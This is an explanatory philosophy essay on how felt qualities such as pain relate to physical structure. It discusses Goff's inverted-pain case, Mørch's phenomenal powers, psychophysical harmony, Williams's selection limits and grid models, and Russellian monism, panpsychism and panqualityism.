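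Goff sees two possible explanations of the absurdity. Ian might be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. Analytic functionalists hold this view because they think "pain" means a state with certain causes and effects, including avoidance. Or Ian might be irrational, because he pursues things that cause him pain even though pain gives him an objective reason to avoid them. Goff concludes that someone who rejects both analytic functionalism and objective values can't explain what is wrong with Ian.

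One reply to Goff is that Ian, like a tree with blue leaves, may seem absurd only because he is unfamiliar. But unlike Ian, such a tree is easy to picture.

A label theorist can explain why Ian is absurd without appealing to values. If we swap the brain's symbols for pain and pleasure along with all their connections, only the symbols change. If we swap the symbols without their connections, the creature behaves differently. Neither swap produces Ian, which would require a feeling that stays pleasant whatever it is connected to, and the label theorist denies that such feelings exist.

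### Mørch's phenomenal powers

Quality realists can also find Ian absurd if they think pain makes people avoid things because of how it feels. Mørch defends this view in *Phenomenal Powers*, in reply to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that we never perceive anything in a cause that forces its effect to follow. However closely we have looked at billiard balls, we can still imagine one striking another without moving it. Mørch thinks pain is an exception, because its feel necessitates an effort to avoid it unless a stronger motive interferes. The view allows that this effort may fail.

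Mørch accepts that we can at least seem to imagine pain leading to pursuit if some outside law connects them, and Ian's world might have such a law. But she finds it inconceivable that pain should make someone pursue it *because of how it feels*. Her claim is not true by definition, since assuming that pain has some effect because of its feel does not specify which effect. The same assumption about a billiard ball would leave its effects open.

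Mørch illustrates the view with Maya, who has never been able to feel pain and grew up without learning that people dislike it. A miracle cures her, and she feels pain for the first time. According to Mørch, Maya could predict straight away that she and everyone else would try to avoid this feeling. She could predict this even if she had touched an electrified wire out of scientific curiosity and held on until someone switched off the current, and so never observed herself trying to escape pain.

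This example is weaker than it looks. Maya holds on, but she presumably feels a strong urge to let go. If Drescher is right that people mistake such urges for badness in the sensation, Maya could base her prediction on the urge. Nobody has tested a real person in Maya's position, and Mørch acknowledges that the story strictly shows only what we think Maya could predict.

Patients with pain asymbolia seem to feel pain without minding it, which is an obvious difficulty for Mørch's theory. She replies that ordinary pain has a feeling of unpleasantness that theirs lacks, and that only pain with this feeling has the power to cause avoidance. Masochists, in her view, pursue pain for the pleasures that come with it. These replies would make the theory empty if "unpleasant" just meant "tending to cause avoidance", so she insists that we identify unpleasantness by how it feels.

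Her theory also suggests why colours seem easier to swap. The feel of red may move us only if we also believe something, such as that red means danger. Or it may move us on its own, but too weakly for us to notice beside our emotions. Someone who experienced red in complete isolation might find it exciting. If so, swapping colours seems to change nothing else only because we overlook the effects colours have on us.

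Functionalists and Mørch therefore agree that pain and avoidance are connected by more than chance. Functionalists think a state counts as pain partly because it produces avoidance, whereas Mørch thinks it produces avoidance because it is pain. The absurdity of Ian's case is evidence against the view that pain's feel and its effects are connected only by chance, but it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

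### James's evolutionary argument

William James argued in 1890 that evolution shows that feelings have effects. Burning, hunger and suffocation harm us and feel bad, while eating and getting our breath back keep us alive and feel good. James thought that natural selection could not explain this pattern if feelings did nothing. Burns could have been pleasant and food agonising, and creatures would still have behaved the same way and left just as many offspring. Mørch's *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers* discusses this as one of the earliest arguments against epiphenomenalism, the view that feelings have no physical effects.

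An epiphenomenalist can reply that a useless feature may come along with a useful one. Jackson gave the example of a polar bear's coat. Its weight does the bear no good, but warm coats are heavy. In the same way, selection could favour a brain state that makes animals pull back from fire, and pain could come with that state. Pain would then accompany harm without causing anything.

This reply doesn't explain why the useful brain state comes with pain instead of pleasure, but James's view doesn't either. Suppose feelings do have effects, but pleasure causes avoidance, as in Ian's world. Selection would then favour animals that felt pleasure when they were burned. As Scientific American's *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought* puts it, such creatures "would pass on their genes just as well as we do". So evolution can explain why burns cause pain only if pain already causes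 avoidance.

James therefore needs to show that feelings have the right effects, not just some effects. Mørch's theory would fill this gap. If pain can produce only avoidance, animals that feel pain when burned will survive and those that feel pleasure will not. *Phenomenal Powers or a Power of the Self?* argues that even this version of the argument is incomplete unless the self has causal powers too.

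### Psychophysical harmony

Philosophers now discuss a more general form of James's puzzle under the name "psychophysical harmony". In *Psychophysical Harmony*, Cutter and Crummett start by assuming that experiences are non-physical and that laws of nature connect them with brain states. An injury causes a brain state that makes someone pull away, and the laws pair that state with pain, which gives the person a reason to pull away. As far as we can tell in advance, the laws could have paired that brain state with pleasure, or paired every brain state with the same buzzing noise.

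People's reports about their experiences also tend to describe those experiences accurately. Cutter and Crummett compare two machines that print words and make sounds. The first always makes a crunching sound before it prints "HIGH", which a common cause would explain. The second makes a high note before it prints "HIGH" and a loud noise before it prints "LOUD". A common cause alone wouldn't explain why its words correctly describe its sounds. Similarly, a brain process that causes both an experience and a report doesn't explain why the report is accurate. Adam Pautz discusses Chalmers's version of this puzzle, in which it seems lucky that the processes that produce our reports about consciousness come with consciousness at all.

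Swapped colours are a partial exception. If the twin's word "red" refers to whatever quality the twin experiences when seeing blood, then "blood looks red to me" is true for both twins. The same reply is much less convincing for Ian, because it is hard to believe that his word "awful" correctly describes bliss when he screams that the knife feels awful.

Cutter and Crummett take harmony as evidence for God, who would have a reason to create it. Suppose that someone thinks atheism ten times as probable as theism, and that harmony is 50 times as likely if God exists. The odds for theism then rise from 1/10 to

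1/10 × 50 = 5

so theism becomes five times as probable as atheism. They call the figure of 50 very conservative, but nobody has a reliable way to count the possible laws or to estimate what God would choose. Pautz, whom they quote, has no solution of his own but doubts the theistic one. If we infer a God who loves harmony from the harmony in the world, he asks, why not infer a God who loves suffering from all the suffering?

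Other explanations need less than a God. Some of the main ones are these:

| Proposed explanation | Reply by Cutter and Crummett |
|---|---|
| Feelings affect the brain | They could have affected it in countless unhelpful ways |
| There are many universes with different laws | Creatures like Ian could also exist and wonder about their laws, so we should still be surprised not to be like him |
| Pain is bad only because we dislike it | If the dislike is itself a feeling, we have to ask why it goes with avoidance |
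| Pain's feel necessitates avoidance | It may necessitate trying, but nothing in the feel guarantees that the right muscles move |

In the last reply, aimed at Mørch, Cutter and Crummett find it hard to imagine pain without an effort to escape, but easy to imagine pain that directly puts out a candle on the other side of the world. Mørch accepts that her theory needs a further principle, that trying to do something tends to bring it about. This still leaves much less to explain than a long list of lucky pairings.

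Functionalism would remove the puzzle about pain most directly. If pain is the state that produces avoidance, it is no coincidence that pain goes with avoidance. Cutter and Crummett answer that most functionalists think we had to discover which functional state pain is. Before investigating, we could not have ruled out that pain was a state that makes creatures seek injury, so functionalism in general did not predict the harmony between pain and avoidance.

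Their answer doesn't work against analytic functionalists, who think that a state which made creatures seek injury would not count as pain. Cutter and Crummett assume that this view is false. But they also object to the broader view that pain's badness depends on behaviour. They imagine a bodiless mind whose experience is exactly like that of someone being tortured. It has no muscles to pull away with, but its experience still seems bad. An analytic functionalist has to deny that such a mind is possible, or say that it is in pain because of what states like its own do in creatures with bodies.

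So harmony is mainly a problem for people who think Ian is possible. The more easily a realist can separate pain from avoidance, the luckier it seems that the two go together. Schmid adds in *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony* that such realists must also explain why the laws connecting brains with experiences apply to anything in the universe at all.

### Qualities and the Price equation

Williams (2025), in *Qualia & Natural Selection*, asks when natural selection could shape qualities if it acts only on physical structure. He uses an equation that the population geneticist George Price published in 1970:

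Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E[w Δz]

Here z is any measurable trait, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. An animal's fitness, w, is its number of offspring compared with the average. The first term, the covariance of fitness and the trait, is the effect of selection. The second is the effect of differences between parents and offspring, such as those caused by mutation.

Suppose half the animals in a population feel −1 when they touch fire and have a fitness of 1.5, while the other half feel 0 and have a fitness of 0.5. The covariance between feeling and fitness is −0.25. If offspring resemble their parents exactly, the average feeling falls from −0.5 to −0.75 in the next generation, so touching fire becomes more unpleasant on average.

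Williams then lets s be a structural trait, such as a brain state, and q the quality that goes with it. He measures how well structure determines quality by a number he calls fidelity:

ŝ = √(Var(E[q | s]) / Var(q))

Fidelity is 1 if the brain state settles the quality completely, and 0 if knowing the brain state doesn't change the quality we should expect on average. Williams next splits q into the part that structure predicts and a remainder. He assumes that the remainder has no correlation with fitness. Selection can then act only on the predictable part, and a standard inequality gives

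|ρ(w, q)| ≤ ŝ

where ρ is the correlation between fitness and quality. If fidelity is 0.1, the correlation can't be stronger than 0.1. When the changes between parents and offspring are much larger than this weakened effect of selection, they swamp it. Williams calls this threshold the Qualitative Selection Limit. In one of his simulations fidelity was 0.006, so structure accounted for only about 0.004 per cent of the variation in quality. The structural trait rose steadily with fitness over the generations, while the quality wandered about.

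Williams also derives a stronger limit, that the correlation between fitness and quality is at most ŝ times the correlation between fitness and structure. He assumes that fitness is linked to quality only through structure, but that isn't enough. Suppose that an animal's temperature is equally likely to be too low (−1), right (0) or too high (1), that its discomfort is 1, 0 or 1, and that its fitness is 0.75, 1.5 or 0.75. Temperature completely determines discomfort, so fidelity is 1. Fitness has no correlation with temperature, because both extremes are equally harmful, but it has a perfect negative correlation with discomfort. The stronger limit would require the size of that correlation, 1, to be no greater than 0. The limit therefore needs a further assumption, such as that the relationship between structure and quality is a straight line. The simpler limit still holds in this example.

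The assumption about the remainder matters more for James's argument. If feelings affected survival in ways that structure did not determine, as some dualists believe, the remainder could be correlated with fitness, and even the simpler limit could fail. Williams's result therefore applies to qualities that add nothing to survival beyond what structure does. It supports the epiphenomenalist's reply to James, because such qualities could still be correlated with benefits if they reliably accompanied useful brain states.

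Williams takes the mapping from structure to quality as given. His limit requires only that the mapping be reliable. In Ian's world, the animals that avoid fire feel 1 instead of −1 when they touch it. Fidelity and the strength of the correlation between quality and fitness stay the same, but the sign of the correlation is reversed. The covariance is now 0.25, and the average feeling rises from 0.5 to 0.75 over one generation. Selection makes touching fire increasingly pleasant, yet the animals avoid it as reliably as ours do.

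## If qualities are real, where do they belong in nature?

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life runs on a grid of cells, each either live or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. Anyone who knows these rules and which cells are live now can work out every later state of the grid.

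*Structure & Quality* (Williams, 2025) uses coloured grids to compare five ways in which qualities might relate to structure. The pattern of cells stands for structure, and the colours stand for qualities such as pain or red. There may be no colours, the pattern may determine the colours, the colours may determine the pattern, the two may share control, or each may completely describe the same events. Williams thinks these are all the possibilities but doesn't claim to have proved it.

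### A grid without colours

Conway's original game has no colours, and it works perfectly well. Illusionists think that nature is similar.

James Ladyman and Don Ross reach a more general conclusion from physics in their book *Every Thing Must Go* (2007): "There are no things. Structure is all there is" (quoted in Konstantinou's *The Metaphysics of Relations & Objections to Ontic Structural Realism*, 2022). Ladyman explains in Interalia Magazine's *Metaphysics Naturalized* that they reject the philosopher's picture of little self-sufficient bits of matter with intrinsic properties. They don't deny that there are tables.

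The usual objection is that relations need something to relate. A Game of Life on paper consists of ink marks, and one on a computer consists of electric charges. Neither appears in the rules, but something has to be live or dead. Bertrand Russell argued in 1903 that numbers, too, can't be mere places in a sequence. If they are anything at all, he wrote, "they must be intrinsically something".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) describes two replies to the argument that relations require qualities. One is that whatever a relation relates turns out to be a further structure, and so on without end. The other, from Michael Esfeld, is that there are objects, but all their properties are relations to other objects. Esfeld's reply is enough to block the argument, because it accepts that relations need objects and denies only that the objects need a nature of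 their own.

Quantum physics gives these replies some support. Two electrons can be in a joint state in which their spins are opposite along any direction, although neither has a definite spin by itself. This relation doesn't follow from anything true of each electron separately. Some relations are therefore not built from intrinsic properties, though intrinsic properties may still exist.

The position is weakest at distinguishing a physical structure from a mathematical one. Three stars and a triangle in a geometry book can have the same structure, but only the stars give off light. When Ladyman and Ross consider what makes a structure physical, they write, "That is a question we refuse to answer." Konstantinou doubts it is obvious that nothing more can be said. Someone who believes in intrinsic natures can say that the stars have them and the mathematical triangle doesn't.

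The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Every Thing Must Go* raises a related problem. People normally describe a pattern of relations with sentences like "whenever x is larger than y, y is not larger than x", where x and y stand for objects. Someone who thinks relations are more basic than objects needs a way to describe the pattern without bringing in objects, and according to the review, the book has almost nothing on how to do this. The logician W. V. Quine showed how to remove such variables by combining predicates directly, but a new notation might only avoid mentioning the objects without showing that there are none.

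### Colours that follow from the pattern

Williams's next grid keeps Conway's rules and adds one more, which makes a cell redder the more live neighbours it has and bluer the fewer it has. The colours exist in this model but have no effect, so the pattern would develop exactly as before if we turned the picture black and white.

Qualities that have no effect on the brain can still carry information about it. Suppose a system has three equally likely patterns, two that produce red and one that produces blue. We can always infer the colour from the pattern. We can also infer the pattern from blue, but red leaves two possibilities. On Williams's measure, knowing the colour removes about 58 per cent of our uncertainty about the pattern. A feeling could likewise be a fairly good guide to what is happening in someone's brain without affecting it.

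Philosophers disagree about why the colours follow from the pattern. *From cacophony to hierarchy* distinguishes dependence that holds because of the laws of nature from dependence that holds in every possible world. Some dualists accept only the first kind. They think qualities are something extra that different laws could have left out, as a programmer could delete the colouring rule. Physicalists think that once the physical facts are in place, there is nothing more to add.

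The simplest physicalist view is the identity theory, on which a pain is a brain state, just as water is H₂O. Its main argument is about causes. When someone pulls a hand out of a fire, nerves and muscles seem to provide a full physical cause of the movement. The pain also seems to be a cause, and it would be strange if the movement were caused twice over, so the pain must be part of the physical cause.

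If the identity theory is right, turning the picture black and white is a misleading test, because the red would be the crowding of live cells, which affects what happens next. Kastrup has argued, citing Chalmers, that conscious states have no effects if physicalism is true. Goff, who is not a physicalist, rejects this in *Response to Bernardo Kastrup* (2020), on his website Conscience and Consciousness. He agrees that physicalists identify felt states with physical states because they think physical causes are complete, but he doesn't agree that felt states then do nothing. If a felt state is a physical state, it has that state's effects, just as water still puts out fires after we learn that it is H₂O.

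The main difficulty for the identity theory is that pain and any particular brain state seem able to exist without each other, as the philosopher Saul Kripke argued in the 1970s. We can explain away a similar impression about water and H2O, because some other liquid could look and taste like water. That explanation doesn't work for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Grover Maxwell replied in 1978 that the impression depends on our thinking we know what brain events are like. In his view, we learn only their structure from science, so for all we know, the pain is part of what science leaves out.

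### Colours that share control

In another of Williams's grids, the rules might be that a red cell dies unless it has exactly two neighbours of any colour, and a blue cell dies unless it has at least two blue neighbours. Nobody could calculate the next step from a black-and-white photograph, because the colours affect which cells survive.

Dualists who think that mind and body affect each other believe in a world like this. Their view fits the way people explain their own behaviour, as when someone says they went to the dentist because a tooth hurt. Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes in 1643 how an immaterial mind could move a body. The grid makes such influence look less mysterious, since a rule can depend on a cell's colour as easily as on its position.

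The larger problem is the lack of evidence. If qualities have effects of their own, physical causes are sometimes incomplete, and Williams points out that experimenters could in principle detect this. Two brains in the same physical state might behave differently afterward, in a way that chance didn't explain. Nobody has found such a case, though nobody has tracked a whole brain closely enough to rule out small effects.

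### A pattern that follows from colours

Williams also imagines a world that has no grid to begin with. Each state is a set of colours, and the laws turn red-green into red-green-blue, and red-green-blue into red-blue. Suppose every colour containing blue appears as a point on a line, and a scientist can observe only the line. The scientist sees points come and go but can't fully predict them, because the laws also depend on reds and greens that never appear on the line.

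Williams links this model with idealism, the view that reality is fundamentally mental, and especially with Kastrup's version. For Kastrup, all of nature is experience, and quantities only describe it. A traveller feels how heavy a suitcase is, and "20 kilograms" is a useful description of what anyone who lifts it will feel. Kastrup thinks materialists mistake the description for what it describes and then wonder how a description could produce a feeling. But a label theorist can reply, as with the length of a rod, that only the number is a description, not the weight itself.

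Kastrup, in *A materialism of qualities?*, also argues that materialists can't solve the problem by saying that colours belong to the surfaces of objects. People see vivid colours in dreams, with no coloured object in front of them, so the same red would have to belong to matter in one case and come from the brain in the other. He gives the example of a picture of a chequered board with two squares printed in the same grey. One looks dark and the other light, but they match when their surroundings are removed. If the light grey had been in the square itself, changing the surroundings could not have removed it.

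A defender of coloured surfaces could say that the light grey is a relation between the square, its surroundings and the viewer. Goff agrees with Kastrup that the red isn't on the rose. In *Are Roses Really Red?* (2022) he contrasts his view with that of Edward Feser, who thinks Galileo should never have taken colours out of objects. Goff instead places the qualities of experience in the intrinsic nature of matter.

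Kastrup adds that a brain can dream of a rainbow, even though a brain on an operating table doesn't have all the rainbow's colours. This point is weaker, because the brain's reddish look is the surgeon's experience and tells us little about what the brain is like in itself.

Idealists face two main problems. They have to explain how one universal experience divides into minds that can't feel each other's pain, and why physics works so well if physical structure is only a partial view of something else. Williams suggests that an idealist could appeal to quantum mechanics, which on some interpretations predicts only probabilities, and say that qualities determine which outcome occurs. But he adds that chance might be basic, with nothing determining the outcome.

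### Qualities as what quantities are quantities of

In *Idealism and the Mind-Body Problem*, Chalmers recalls a saying from his student days that people start as materialists, become dualists, then panpsychists, and end up as idealists. Panpsychists think that consciousness, or something like it, is present throughout nature. Many reach this view through Russellian monism, which develops Russell's and Eddington's suggestions about what underlies the measurements of physics.

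The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* explains that the view adds two claims to Russell's point that physics describes only structure. The first is that something underlies this structure, as a ball's round shape underlies its tendency to roll. The second is that this same thing helps make up conscious experience. In Goff's version, physical quantities are quantities of felt qualities.

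The view is appealing because it addresses two problems at once. Physics seems to require something that has the structure it describes, and qualities seem to need a place among physical causes. If qualities are what has the structure, they don't have to act on matter from outside. The view also allows Mary to learn a new fact about the physical world when she sees the rose, because her books described only structure.

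Strawson (2002), in *Real materialism*, argues that materialists should always have believed that experience is physical, since they hold that everything is physical and experience is real. This seems impossible, he says, only to people who think physics has shown what matter is like. He thinks we know some of the nature of matter directly, because with experience "the having is the knowing". He still assumed then that matter also had a non-experiential side, but by 2006 he was defending panpsychism.

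The step from brains to everything else is the weakest part of the argument. Even if people know what some events in their own brains are like, those events are a tiny and unusual sample of nature. Goff can argue that it is simpler to suppose all matter has one sort of nature than two. That is a reason to take panpsychism seriously, but not strong evidence for it.

Robert Howell objects that the qualities still make no causal difference. If a different quality had underlain the charge of electrons, electrons would repel each other just as they do now, so which quality it is makes no difference to how they behave. Some Russellian monists reply that something can cause an effect even if something else could have produced the same effect. Others deny that the qualities are interchangeable. Mørch, for example, argues that pain produces avoidance because of how it feels.

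The most serious difficulty is the combination problem. Nobody has explained how the feelings of many particles could add up to one person's experience of blue. William James pointed out in 1890 that any group of minds could seemingly exist without forming a further mind. The members of a choir each have experiences, for example, but the choir apparently has none of its own. Some Russellian monists reply that introspection may miss the component feelings, as it can miss the overtones in a guitar note. This would explain why we don't notice those feelings, but not how they combine.

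*Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism* (2025) looks for an answer in quantum mechanics. Since entangled particles have a joint state that their separate states don't determine, an entangled system might be a single thing with a single experience. Ladyman and other structural realists use the same fact to argue against intrinsic natures. The case in *Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe* (2025) depends on future evidence that robust entangled states exist in the brain and are linked to neuron firing.

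### Carriers that need not be felt

A physicalist can accept that structure needs a carrier but deny that the carrier is anything like a feeling. One candidate is solidity, which John Locke thought was the reason bodies keep each other out, and not merely the fact that they do. Other candidates are the formless "prime matter" of the Aristotelian tradition and causal powers that explain why an electron attracts a proton.

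The claim that structure must be the structure of something doesn't show that matter has felt qualities, because solidity could be that something just as well as redness could. But it's hard to see how solidity would help explain experience. Mary could presumably learn all about solidity and causal powers in her black-and-white room, and seeing a red rose would still surprise her.

A physicalist could instead propose a carrier that Mary's books can't describe but that is felt only when matter is suitably arranged. Morris (2016), in *Russellian Physicalism, Bare Structure, and Swapped Inscrutables*, doubts that such carriers would be physical in a sense that should satisfy physicalists. Some philosophers argue that these carriers would count as physical because they support all physical structure as well as experience. Morris replies that they might still be specially tied to experience in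 a way physicalists should reject.

### Red that nobody sees

People normally assume that a tomato stays red when everyone leaves the kitchen. In *A Panqualityist Manifesto* (2024), Sam Coleman uses this assumption to show that the idea of a quality no one is aware of at least makes sense, though he doesn't need the red to be on the tomato. On his view, panqualityism, matter everywhere, including in our brains, has qualities of the same broad class as the ones we experience, but we are aware of only a few of them.

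Coleman's main argument against panpsychism is that pains and emotions can be unconscious. A migraine can last for days without the person feeling it all the time, and people can be angry all afternoon and realise it only when a friend points it out. A pain can also wake someone up, and Coleman thinks it must have existed before they felt it. If consciousness were built into every quality, as panpsychists believe, there could be no unconscious pains or emotions. Some philosophers say that an unconscious pain is only a tendency to produce a conscious one. Coleman replies that a tendency to produce a pain is not itself a pain, just as a bomb that could explode is not yet exploding.

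Waking is a less convincing example than anger. A damage signal could wake a sleeper and produce the first pain a moment later, with no unfelt pain before it. Anger affects what people say and do all afternoon, so it is more plausible that something like the emotion was there throughout. But a label theorist could describe that state as a pattern of brain activity without mentioning qualities.

Panqualityism avoids one part of the combination problem, since particles have no minds to combine, but it has to explain awareness instead. According to Closer To Truth's *Coleman's Panqualityism*, a summary that Coleman approved in July 2026, an organism becomes conscious when its qualities are suitably organised and some further structure, such as a representation of its own states, makes them available to it.

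Chalmers objects that we can imagine a creature with all the right qualities in its brain, organised in the right way, but with no awareness of them. If so, awareness is something beyond the qualities and their organisation, and panqualityism doesn't account for it. Coleman answers that awareness has no feel of its own. He thinks that when someone sees red, the felt part is all in the red, so a structural account of awareness can be complete. Even if he is right, a note in a medical file can represent a patient's pain without making anyone feel it, so he still has to explain why representing an unseen red makes it seen.

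Coleman replies that panpsychists need a similar relation. Even if every particle in two people's heads is conscious, something still has to explain why some of the feelings belong to one person and the rest to the other. He thinks his relation both makes the qualities conscious and makes them belong to someone.

### Two descriptions of the same grid

In Williams's last model, the cells follow Conway's rules, and each cell's colour records exactly which cells are live in the block of nine centred on it. A block can have 2⁹, or 512, patterns of live and dead cells, so the grid needs 512 colours. A cell's colour determines whether it will be live at the next step. We can run the game by rules about live and dead cells or by rules about colours, and the results always agree.

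Williams is most attracted to a model in which neither the mental nor the physical description is more basic, so a feeling and a brain state could each explain behaviour without competing. He connects this model with Russellian monism. He pictures events joined by arrows from causes to effects. Grouping the arrows by where they start shows objects acting on the world, which he calls the physical view, while grouping them by where they end shows the influences that reach each point, which he calls the mental view.

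But equivalence of this kind is easy to get. Let F be the rule that takes each pattern to the next, and let φ be any colour code that gives different patterns different colours. We can then always write a matching rule for colours:

G(q) = φ(F(φ⁻¹(q)))

We turn the colour q back into its pattern, run the ordinary rule on it and turn the result into a colour again. Any other code for matching colours to patterns would work equally well, including one that swapped two colours throughout. So the colours in this model could be mere labels, and their equivalence with the patterns doesn't show that felt red has any effect of its own.

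Williams's example with arrows also needs an extra condition. He gives each event i a value xᵢ that moves towards the values of the events with arrows to it:

dxᵢ/dt = β Σ (xⱼ − xᵢ)

He then tries to derive the same changes from a single energy for the whole system, which falls as connected values become more alike. Suppose A has the value 0, B has the value 10, and the only arrow runs from A to B. Under the first method, B falls towards 0 and A stays where it is. Under the second, both move to 5. The two methods agree only if influence runs equally in both directions, and in nature it often doesn't. Light from a star affects an astronomer's eye, for example, but the astronomer has hardly any effect on the star.

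### Where pain and pleasure would begin

None of the colours in these grids is pleasant or unpleasant. Each account of where qualities belong therefore needs something further to explain valence, and the options differ:

| Position | What valence would be | Below the level of organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Identity theory | A state of the nervous system | Absent |
| Dualism | Basic, if laws connect brain states directly with hurting and enjoying | Absent, unless the laws also cover simpler things |
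| Panpsychism | Basic, or built up from neutral feelings | Possibly present in a faint form |
| Panqualityism | A quality of matter, or a product of how qualities are organised | Possibly present but unfelt |
| Idealism | Basic, or a form that experience takes in some minds | Possibly present in the universal mind |
| Structural realism | A pattern found in animals | Absent |

Physics makes it difficult even for panpsychists to say that pain is basic. All electrons have the same mass and charge, so they presumably have the same quality too. The electrons in a person's brain during a toothache are no different from the ones there when that person enjoys a peach. The contrast between the two experiences would then have to come mainly from how the particles are arranged. A panpsychist who accepts this agrees with the structuralist about what makes pain differ from pleasure, but disagrees about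 what is arranged.

Panpsychism may also imply that some suffering goes unnoticed. Coleman (2025), in *Panpsychism's problem of evil?*, argues that if smaller conscious subjects make up a person's consciousness, there seem to be many subjects inside each human body. Many panpsychists think that anything conscious matters morally, so they have to consider how well those subjects' lives are going. One of them might be in pain while the person feels fine. Panpsychists can reply that these simple subjects feel nothing good or bad, but then they need to explain how good and bad feelings arise from neutral ones.

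Coleman's own view has a similar problem when someone with a migraine stops feeling it for an hour. If the quality of the pain is still there, he has to decide whether it is still awful. Most people would call that hour a relief. If they are right, the quality alone is not enough to make pain bad, because the awfulness depends on the person's awareness of the quality or reaction to it.
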